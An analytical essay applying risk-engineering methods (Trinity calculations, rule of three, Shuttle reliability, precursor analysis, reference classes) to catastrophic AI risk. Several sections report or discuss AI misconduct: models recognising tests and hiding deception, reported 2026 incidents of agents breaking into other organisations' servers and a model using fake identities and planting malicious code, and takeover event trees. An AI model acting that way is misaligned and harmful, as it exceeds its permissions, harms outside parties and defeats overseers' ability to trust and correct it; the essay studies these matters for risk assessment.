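In 1945 nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so known physics had not quite settled the question. The physicists compensated by deliberately exaggerating the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch, and radiation still removed energy faster than the reactions released it. The ratio of energy loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, and the 1946 report acknowledged that its conclusion might not hold for bombs far larger than those then under consideration. It also called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at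 Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found that nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed.

Bethe later wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In the notation of Ord and colleagues, he was saying that P(X | A) is zero. That does not settle how likely a flaw was in July 1945, before the measurements, and the Castle Bravo physicists were wrong by a factor of two to four on a related problem nine years later. A mistake of that size would have mattered for Trinity only if the safety factor was small, and Bethe's estimates indicated that the bomb would not heat the air nearly enough for ignition. His confidence was well founded, though the calculation was less settled before the test than it looks today.

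Several things that made this calculation possible are missing for AI. The physicists could reduce the danger to two quantities and compare them, but AI developers have no equation that relates how they train a model to what it will try to do. The physicists could also assume the worst about nitrogen and still find that the atmosphere was safe. If developers assume the worst about an advanced AI system, that it is very capable and hostile, the result is a catastrophe, so their safety argument has to assume something less than the worst case. Nitrogen nuclei also react the same way in an accelerator as in the air, whereas a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

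Worst-case assumptions may still work for narrow questions. For example, a developer might show that a system without access to a network or a laboratory could do only limited damage, however hostile it was. The argument would no longer apply if somebody connected the system to the internet.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* draws a different lesson from Trinity. It cites Amodei's warning of September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, and asks people who make such claims to support them as carefully as the physicists did. That is a fair request to make of forecasters. But the physicists tried to show that the air would not burn, rather than waiting for Teller to prove that it would, and the test went ahead once they believed they had succeeded. Trinity is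 therefore a precedent for placing the burden of proof on the people who want to run the experiment, although it also shows that an alarming possibility can prove unfounded once someone works through the physics.

### Calculating a "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to do a similar calculation. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he and three students define the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. They named it after Arthur Compton and the limit he is supposed to have set for the bomb. The Guardian gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million, but the 1959 magazine article behind the story gives three in one million, about nine times as high. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller,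 Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe thought the article's author had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

Tegmark's proposal does not depend on that history. He says companies can't just say "we feel good about it" but "have to calculate the percentage". He calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hopes that if several companies calculated this probability and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

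A published figure would at least let outsiders see which assumptions a company had made. But Tegmark's figure and a company's very low one would not deserve the same trust, even if both calculations were equally careful. Suppose each calculation has a 1 in 5 chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is flawed.

1. For Tegmark's 90%, the total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.
2. For a company that calculated one in a million, the total is about 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

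The doubt lowers Tegmark's estimate by less than a fifth, from 90% to 74%, and both figures would call for the same response. The same doubt raises the company's estimate 20,000-fold. A regulator should therefore ask for far better support for a low Compton constant than for a high one. Agreement among companies would provide some of that support, but only if they had not all borrowed the same assumptions, and they would all still have a commercial reason to prefer a low figure.

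### What a clean record can exclude

A company could avoid theory by pointing to experience. If trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure, p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%.

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

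By the statistical rule of three, an analyst who sees no failures in 300 trials can exclude, with about 95% confidence, a risk above about 1 in 100 per trial. The true risk may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that.

#### The Space Shuttle

Before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/24, or 12.5% per flight, and the exact formula gives 11.7%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, found that estimates of the risk ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He remarked in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights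 without a loss to support that figure from the flight record alone.

The 24 successful flights gave little reason to prefer either estimate. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successes was 0.99²⁴, or 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only 1.3. The loss of *Challenger* on the next flight was 1,000 times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'.

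According to the NASA paper *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a proper analysis after the accident put the risk at roughly 1 in 100. NASA had stopped making such analyses during the Apollo programme because the estimates were disturbingly high and it wanted to avoid public concern. By the time the fleet retired, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

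*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares the *Challenger* decision with decisions about AI. In response to the objection that the Shuttle's engineers had objective probabilities while AI researchers have only opinions, it argues that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers had no large trials either and had to rely partly on judgement. That is true, but the engineers could inspect the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and AI developers have no comparable part to inspect. On several earlier flights, the engineers had found hot gas damage to the type of seal that later failed.

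#### One in a billion per hour

Testing cannot practically show that a system meets aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. By the rule of three, the system would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would need 340 years. In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA, and separately Littlewood and Strigini in London, argued on these grounds that nobody can demonstrate such reliability for software by testing it. An engineer who claims it has to argue from knowledge of the design, and that argument may be flawed.

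Chatbots accumulate trials much faster than aircraft. At a billion conversations a day, a single day without a catastrophe would lower the upper bound to 3 in a billion per conversation, which still allows an average of three catastrophes a day.

Counting years avoids this illusion. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people have now used such systems for about four years without a catastrophe. If the yearly risk had been constant, this record would rule out only risks above 53% a year (calculated with the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials). Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would require a clean record of 30,000 years.

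An analyst can also estimate the chance that a clean run will continue. If the analyst starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, a system that has run for t years without failing has a chance of t/(t + s) of running for s more. After four clean years, the chance of another four is 50%, and the chance of another 40 is about 9%. These odds are low partly because the starting assumption gives a lot of weight to very high failure rates. Someone with good independent reasons to think the system safe would get better odds because of those reasons, rather than because of the four clean years.

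### Why each new model partly restarts the count

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. AI developers replace their models every few months, so most models never build up a long record, and the record of an old model is only indirect evidence about a new one.

Some of the evidence from an old model carries over to a new one. A company may have trained both models in similar ways, used the same filters and monitors, and sold them to the same customers. But the old model may have caused no disaster because it wasn't able to. If it could not break into a power station's computers, its clean record does not show whether it would have done so given the ability. The new model may have that ability, so its first day of use also tests this for the first time.

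Suppose customers gave the old model a million tasks without a serious failure. The upper bound on its risk of serious failure is then 3 in a million per task. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that the new model is similar enough for this bound to apply, and that otherwise its risk is 1 in 1,000 per task. Using the same formula as for a flawed argument, the new model's risk is at most 0.9 × 3/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 10,000. This is about 34 times the old bound, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the new model is different. Another 10 million clean tasks with the old model would barely change this estimate. The developer would learn much more by finding out how the two models differ.

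The same problem arises with new spacecraft. NASA's safety advisers have warned that the actual risk of a new vehicle, especially on its early flights, may be much higher than the calculated risk. In its guidance, NASA therefore tells programmes to leave a margin between the calculated risk and the highest acceptable risk. An AI regulator could require a wider margin for a model with new abilities and reduce that margin as experience with the model accumulates.

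### Failures that nobody notices

A record can look clean because nobody has noticed the failures. A flat spare tyre is a hidden failure, and so is a clogged pipe that nobody discovers until steam has to escape through it. MIRI's engineer describes a more dangerous one, in which a valve that should cut off fuel to a malfunctioning furnace sticks open. The refinery runs normally until the furnace malfunctions, and then what would have been an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire.

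Inspection greatly affects whether such a valve will work when needed. Suppose it sticks about once in ten years on average, at a random moment. If workers test it every year and repair it when necessary, it is stuck about 5% of the time. If nobody tests it, there is a 63% chance that it is stuck by the end of the tenth year. Either way, the furnace could have a perfect record for those ten years if the valve was never needed.

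AI systems have safeguards of this kind too, such as a procedure for shutting down a model that has begun to resist its operators. Years without needing the procedure don't show whether it would work, so the developer has to test it, as the refinery tests the valve.

AI adds a further difficulty because a model, unlike a refinery valve, may learn to recognise when it is being tested. Developers sometimes put a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If it does deceive them, they have found a failure, and they can train the model until it passes the test. MIRI's engineer warns that such training may also make the model better at recognising tests or at hiding its deception, which would turn a visible failure into a hidden one.

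After such training, a better test score could mean that the model has become more honest or better at concealment. Developers can reduce this ambiguity by keeping some tests out of training and by looking for evidence that does not depend on the model's answers, such as signs of deception in its internal workings. Neither method is reliable enough yet for a regulator to give passed tests the same weight as an equal number of successful flights.

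### Records that only survivors can read

Any record we can read will show no human extinction, because nobody would be left to read it after one. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants all develop a technology with a 50% chance of killing everyone on the planet. The inhabitants of about 500 planets survive, and their historians find that the technology has never caused an extinction there. Historians on planets where the technology was harmless find the same. None of these historians can use their survival to work out whether their technology was dangerous or harmless.

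The rule of three would mislead these historians. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, so the rule would seem to exclude a yearly extinction risk above 3/80, or about 4%. But anyone alive to look back would see 80 years without extinction, whatever the risk had been.

The Brookhaven collider's safety argument contained a mistake of this kind. Physicists had reasoned that collisions in an accelerator must be safe because cosmic rays constantly cause violent collisions in the Earth's atmosphere and on the Moon, and these had never destroyed anything. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival could not count as evidence. As Ord and colleagues recount, the two then corrected for the effect using a model of when planets form. If such disasters were common, observers would mostly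 find themselves on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. The corrected risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the argument's conclusion was probably right despite the flaw.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Some hold that people should favour theories on which more observers exist, and on that view survival is evidence of safety. The disagreement matters only for disasters that would leave hardly anyone alive. An accident that killed a million people would leave many witnesses, so the absence of such accidents is ordinary evidence of safety.

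Tegmark and Bostrom could correct the collider argument because astronomers had a model of when planets form. Nobody has a comparable model of when civilisations build advanced AI and how many survive. The best available evidence therefore comes from smaller failures, which people survive and can study. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk model against smaller disasters wherever it predicts them too, since a model that is wrong about those is probably wrong about the large one.

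### Near misses as evidence

Accident-precursor analysis is a method for learning from events that could have become accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run such a programme since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Eighteen months before that accident, a relief valve stuck open at another American plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators at first misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. At Three Mile Island, a similar valve stuck open, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

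The analyst takes an event that has happened and draws the rest of its event tree. The analyst treats whatever failed in the event as failed and estimates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Here is an invented example.

1. A reactor loses its outside power supply, and one of its two backup generators does not start. Both of these things happened, so each has a probability of 1.
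2. The other generator did start, but it fails 1 time in 50.
3. If it had failed, the operators would have had to restore power before the core overheated, and they would have been too late 1 time in 20.
4. The chance that this event would have led to core damage was 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000.

Adding up these chances over a year gives a rough estimate of how many accidents to expect, even in an industry that has had none. Ten events in a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, give an expected 0.01 accidents, or about one a century. The American programme counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million.

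#### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed events that could serve as precursors. In July, Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and OpenAI said that its system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Korea Times, *AI industry debate*, 2026). Meta disclosed a similar case in August (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, 2026). Egan also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that an Anthropic model had, without prompting, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

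A precursor analysis depends on which safeguards failed and which remained. In the cases where agents broke into other organisations, the models' training did not keep them within their task, and the test environment did not contain them. The remaining safeguards were people's ability to notice and stop the agents, and the limits on what the agents were trying to do. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, says he thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

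If he is right, the remaining branches of the tree are whether agents in a similar incident would want to take over, and whether they would succeed before somebody stopped them. Suppose the first has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 10. Each incident would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a successful takeover, and ten incidents a year would bring the annual chance to about 1 in 1,000. These figures are invented. Nuclear analysts know how often backup generators fail because operators test them regularly, but nobody has measured how often agents in such incidents would want to take over.

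On the second branch, The Korea Times describes the International AI Safety Report of 2026 as finding that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. That suggests a chance well below 1 in 10 for the systems the report considered, but the report came out before the July disclosures and several more capable models.

The number of incidents also matters. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most were probably trivial. But if 20,000 of them each had a one in a million chance of becoming a disaster, the expected number of disasters would be 0.02. Developers therefore need to sort such cases by how many safeguards were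 left, as the nuclear programme does, not just by the damage they caused.

#### The objection that these were only tests

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, self-described long-standing proponents of technological progress, think people have read far too much into these events. They argue that every high-profile incident involved models in training or in conditions meant to test their limits. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off strong safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. The writers compare this to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to extremes to find out when it will fail. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards.

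Precursor analysis can account for the missing safeguards by putting them back into the tree. If the commercial safeguards would have stopped 99 such attempts in 100, then the chance of the same event in a released product is a hundredth of the chance in the test. Alarmed accounts of the incidents often leave out this reduction. However, the calculation overstates the reduction if the safeguards share a weakness with the model they are supposed to control.

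The test-flight comparison also has a weak point, because test pilots fly where a crash will hurt few bystanders, while these agents broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. The test environment was itself a safeguard, and it failed even though nobody had switched it off. A developer also has to train and test new models without the commercial safeguards, and a thief would run a stolen model without those safeguards too. The test conditions were therefore fairly realistic for the risk before release and the risk of theft.

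The objection is strongest against using the incidents to estimate an accident rate for products in ordinary use. The developers chose conditions that made trouble more likely, and the public accounts do not make clear how many test runs ended without incident. Three break-ins in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than three in ten million. The point about released models has a similar gap. The absence of clear evidence is a clean record, and its value depends on how long the record is and how well anyone has looked for hidden failures. Developers could supply much of the missing information, and a regulator could require them to report how many runs they made, under what conditions, which safeguards were switched on, and how many of those safeguards were still working when somebody stopped the agents.

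## The argument against forecasting AI from past technologies

The incidents of 2026 are at least evidence about AI systems, whereas many predictions about AI rest on the record of other technologies. People who are not worried point out that earlier generations feared trains, electricity and nuclear power, and that humanity survived them all. People who are worried point out that many species of large animal died out after humans reached their part of the world. Both groups make outcome forecasts from past cases, and the argument against this has six steps.

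1. A base rate can forecast a new case only if the new case resembles the old ones in whatever produced their outcomes.
2. For advanced AI, the features that made earlier technologies turn out as they did are either absent or not known to be present.
3. Advanced AI belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, and past data cannot determine which class is the right one.
4. The record of past technologies therefore provides no outcome forecast for AI, whether reassuring or alarming.
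5. To use a method of risk reasoning, someone needs only a decision of the same form, namely whether to accept an uncertain harm for the sake of a benefit.
6. A regulator can therefore apply the methods of risk engineering to AI without predicting how AI will turn out.

A similarity between two technologies helps predict an outcome only if it bears on that outcome. A new steam valve may have the same colour, size and maker as a thousand valves that never stuck. If those valves worked because of an alloy that the new one lacks, their record is no reason to trust it. Their record could be a reason to trust a valve from a different maker if it used the same alloy.

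The claim that AI has the relevant features is easier to dispute. Earlier technologies arguably turned out tolerably because their accidents killed few enough people, and happened often enough, for others to learn from them. Steam boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and engineers studied the wreckage and wrote better standards. Boilers also had no aims of their own, so they did not resist repair. Today's chatbots share these features to a fair extent, since developers see and correct many of their mistakes. But the forecasts at issue concern systems that could outperform people at most intellectual work. Nobody knows whether people would still be able to correct such a system after its first serious accident, or whether it would conceal its faults.

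A forecaster can rely on the safety record of past technologies only by knowing that AI resembles them in the relevant ways, so not knowing whether it does is enough to block the forecast. But the record would become useful again if researchers worked out what made earlier technologies safe and showed that advanced AI shared it.

### Choosing the reference class

The English logician John Venn described the trouble with reference classes in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but for an English patient with tuberculosis, one gives a 10% chance of benefit and the other 90%. The doctor could count only English people with tuberculosis, if enough of them had gone to Madeira. But the patient also has an age, an occupation and a family history, and if the doctor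 keeps narrowing the class to match the patient exactly, it will soon contain only the patient.

Philosophers used to treat the reference class problem mainly as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other accounts of probability, including degrees of belief, as long as the account puts any real constraint on what people should believe. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The patient then has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, rather than a single chance. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which one the doctor should act on. Likewise, one analyst could state the chance of extinction given that AI is a powerful new technology, and another the chance given that AI is a newly arrived, more capable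 species. Both could be right, and a regulator who wants one number would still not know which to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 of whom paid for admission. Ten of the 1,000 are Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. With these particular numbers, however, it is possible to work out that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be counted twice, and Alfred is the only person in both groups. Reasoning about his particular case works better here than any of the three base rates.

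Insurers and hospitals can manage this problem because they make many predictions. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% chance of returning to hospital within 12 weeks, and another gives each a 10% chance. The hospital can check whether the number who return is closer to 400 or 100, then correct whichever model was wrong. Roth and Tolbert show that this can be done systematically, so two models cannot both fit the data and still give different predictions for a large share of the patients. This method doesn't work for a single prediction, such as one about the arrival of advanced AI, because there is no large group of civilisations on which to compare two forecasts.

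### One history and two forecasts

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record. It puts the chance of failure in the next case at (failures + 1)/(cases + 2).

1. Before seeing any cases, treat every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible.
2. After n cases without a failure, the weight on each p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of such a record if p were the true rate.
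3. The average of p under these weights is 1/(n + 2).

An analyst who counts 100 powerful technologies, none of which caused human extinction, gets 1/102, or about 1%. Another analyst objects that most of the 100 are irrelevant because they, like the plough, could never have caused extinction. She keeps only the two she judges most similar to AI, perhaps nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and gets 1/4, or 25%. Both analysts have the facts right and applied the rule correctly, but their answers differ by a factor of about 25.

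Statisticians often prefer a slightly different starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and near 1. With this prior, the estimate for a record with no failures is 1/(2n + 2).

| Technologies counted, none of which caused extinction | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
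| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million |

The top row shows how much the answer depends on the starting assumption. An analyst with no cases calculates a 50% chance of extinction because the method starts by treating two possible outcomes as equally likely. With three outcomes (benefit, serious harm and extinction), the same method would start at a third, and after two harmless technologies it would give 20% instead of 25%.

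The bottom row matters to anyone who has set a limit of one in a million. To get an estimate that low from Laplace's rule, an analyst would need a list of about a million harmless technologies. The rule therefore gives almost every new invention an estimate above the limit, whether or not the invention is dangerous. A high estimate from a short list is not evidence of danger. No list of realistic length could show that an invention meets the limit, even without the separate problem that only survivors can compile such a list.

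### Counting every class at once

One response is to combine many classes. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) did this for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across most tasks. The table gives his estimates of the chance of extinction within 50 years, with two different averages for each class.

| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
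|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI incidents so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

The figures for earlier inventions use the Jeffreys prior. The formula implies that he counted about 7, 9 or 81 threatening inventions, depending on the definition. He considers the results too high because they start from even odds and ignore other knowledge. For AI incidents, he fitted distributions to a handful of deaths and extrapolated to 8 billion. None of the distributions passed a test of fit, and he warns readers to be very sceptical of the result. The geometric mean for that class is also above the top of the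 range, which is impossible for a true average, presumably because of a mistake in the weighting.

The class of capable species shows the reference class problem within a single row. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if the class contains only humans. Freitas-Groff also considered all eight living species of great ape. The other seven seem to have driven nothing extinct, so the average fell to 6.25%. Across about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. All three calculations use the same facts about megafauna and differ only in which species they include in the class. Someone who thinks humans are special because they are the most intelligent species will prefer the 50% figure, but that assumes a theory about why the megafauna died out, which the extinction count alone does not establish.

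To combine the classes, he chose weights by judgement, giving the most to capable species, less to other proposed causes of extinction, and far less to the rest. The weighted arithmetic mean was 3.75%, more than a hundred times the weighted geometric mean of 0.032%. They differ so much because small numbers hardly affect the arithmetic mean, whereas every factor of ten counts equally in the geometric mean. For example, two equally weighted classes at 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of about 5% and a geometric mean of 0.1%.

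The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Spread over the 47 years from 2023, the low end is about twice a limit of one in a million a year, and the high end is about 3,500 times that limit. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers it as a starting point for adjustment. He thinks it shows that concern about AI does not depend on pure speculation, and that most classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50%. The exercise is more useful for showing which class a given estimate relies on. Any estimate above 50% from this table has to rely on either the mammoths or the share of car models that manufacturers recall.

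### Estimating without a reference class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also argue that AI is a "normal technology", reject estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI as a basis for policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good forecasting record.

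Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition, so AI differs from other subjects in degree. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI is much harder still, because the classes people propose for it, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

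No asteroid large enough to end civilisation has struck in recorded history, but scientists can estimate how often one will. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how frequency falls as size increases, and they can calculate roughly how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Small and large asteroids obey the same physics, so they are similar enough for a base rate to apply. Nobody has a comparable theory linking small AI accidents to large ones. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control it.

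That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' upper-quartile estimate (12%) was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate.

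Forecasters' records on other questions cannot show who is right about such a small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better score. Someone could therefore exaggerate tiny risks by a factor of 10,000 and still be among the best forecasters of elections and wars.

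The essay suggests that published estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it. That may be so, but people who think the risk is negligible also have no reference class, theory or relevant record to support their view. The essay's strongest argument is that governments owe an explanation to anyone they restrict, such as a company that wants to release a model openly. But a government that allows a release also owes an explanation to the people who will bear the risk and may reasonably object.

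### Trends and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason to distrust long-range forecasts of history, including those that extrapolate a trend instead of counting past technologies, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict scientifically what people will come to know, since anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history insofar as it depends on new knowledge. The outcome of AI depends on such knowledge, including whether anybody finds a reliable way to give a model the aims its developers intend.

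Popper accepted conditional predictions, which say what will happen if certain conditions hold. An event tree contains only such predictions, for example that a reactor core will overheat if the backup generator fails and nobody restores power in time. He thought long-range forecasts could be derived from them only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, like the solar system. His argument is also compatible with predicting the pace of progress without predicting its content. For decades, chipmakers correctly predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, without knowing how later engineers would achieve this.

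Longer extrapolations have a worse record. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) study the dispute over whether AI will transform society, for better or worse. They recount that in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "law of acceleration" from the growth of coal production. He predicted that by 2025 technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Progress in 2025 was fast, but it did not match his prediction.

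The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about a similar extrapolation, although Modis supplied much of the data that Kurzweil used. Kurzweil sees exponential growth leading to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Early data are not enough to tell which of them is right. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year is at first hard to distinguish from one that begins with almost the same growth but has a ceiling of 1,000.

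| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

If the measurements had any noise, an analyst in year 5 could not tell the curves apart, though within ten years the curves would differ by a factor of more than 30.

Assuming an S-curve is no safer than assuming exponential growth. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and predicted it would level off at about 72%, though he admitted that the figure was only notional. Adoption in the United States has since reached about 92%. Fisher and Severini therefore criticise both sceptics who treat S-curves as a law of nature and enthusiasts who treat exponential growth as one. Graeme Snooks, one of the sceptics they discuss, accuses Kurzweil of unscientific "historicism", Popper's word for the search for laws of history.

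Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect a transformation bear a heavier burden of proof, and must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that history follows stable long-run patterns, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. That is a fair demand to make of Kurzweil, but someone who expects a transformation because of what current systems can do, and how fast they are improving, does not need a law covering all of history.

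They also point out that predictions about AI can affect the outcome. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to get there first, and their race may make the belief come true. A reassuring forecast could prove wrong if it leads people to neglect the precautions that would have made it true. The frequency of asteroid impacts is easier to forecast partly because forecasts do not affect it.

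### Coffee, tobacco and mammoths

A past fear that came to nothing shows only that such fears can be mistaken. People often defend AI by citing one. They argue, for example, that rulers and physicians once warned against coffee, which turned out to be harmless, so the fears about AI are probably mistaken too. Tobacco and leaded petrol are examples on the other side, since both harmed a great many people before most of the public took the danger seriously.

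Forecasting from such cases requires knowing how often alarms prove false, and a list of examples helps with this only if nobody has picked them to support a conclusion. Suppose one person thinks 80% of alarms are false and another thinks 40% are. If an alarm drawn at random turns out to be false, that favours the higher figure by two to one. But finding a false alarm by looking for one favours neither figure, because the search would have succeeded either way.

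Even a complete list of alarms would be hard to use. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the predicted disaster did not happen. The warning worked, but a careless historian might count it as a false alarm. The share of alarms that end badly depends on how people responded to each one, so people cannot use it to decide how much they need to respond to the next.

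People who worry about AI also make the mistake of forecasting from selected past cases. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People tell this story to suggest that experts who doubt superintelligence will be wrong too. It is a good answer to anyone who claims certainty, but experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. Similarly, predicting that humans will probably die out because the mammoths did relies on the most frightening comparison available, and is as selective as citing 100 harmless inventions for reassurance.

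The argument applies only to forecasts based on past technologies. An alarmed researcher may have evidence that models learn to deceive their developers, and a confident one may have evidence that monitors catch them, but each has to defend that evidence directly. Lacking a forecast is also no reason to put the chance of disaster at 50% or to treat it as negligible.

### Is a broad class better than none?

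Professional forecasters object that people have to decide something, and that even a poor base rate is better than a guess. They add that numbers are clearer than phrases such as "a real possibility", which readers interpret very differently. They can also point to successes with events that looked unique. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% in late January and to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

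This is a good defence of stating probabilities, which is compatible with the argument. A developer who writes "5%" has committed to a figure that others can question, and they can ask what would change it. But the Metaculus forecasters moved from 34% to 70% by following the news about this particular dispute, not by consulting a base rate, and they found out within weeks whether they were right.

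The argument for using a broad class is that more examples reduce the error from a small sample, but they cannot correct for examples of the wrong kind. If an insurer added the records of 10 million pensioners to the data it uses to price a 19-year-old driver's policy, its estimate of the driver's risk would become very precise but would be much too low.

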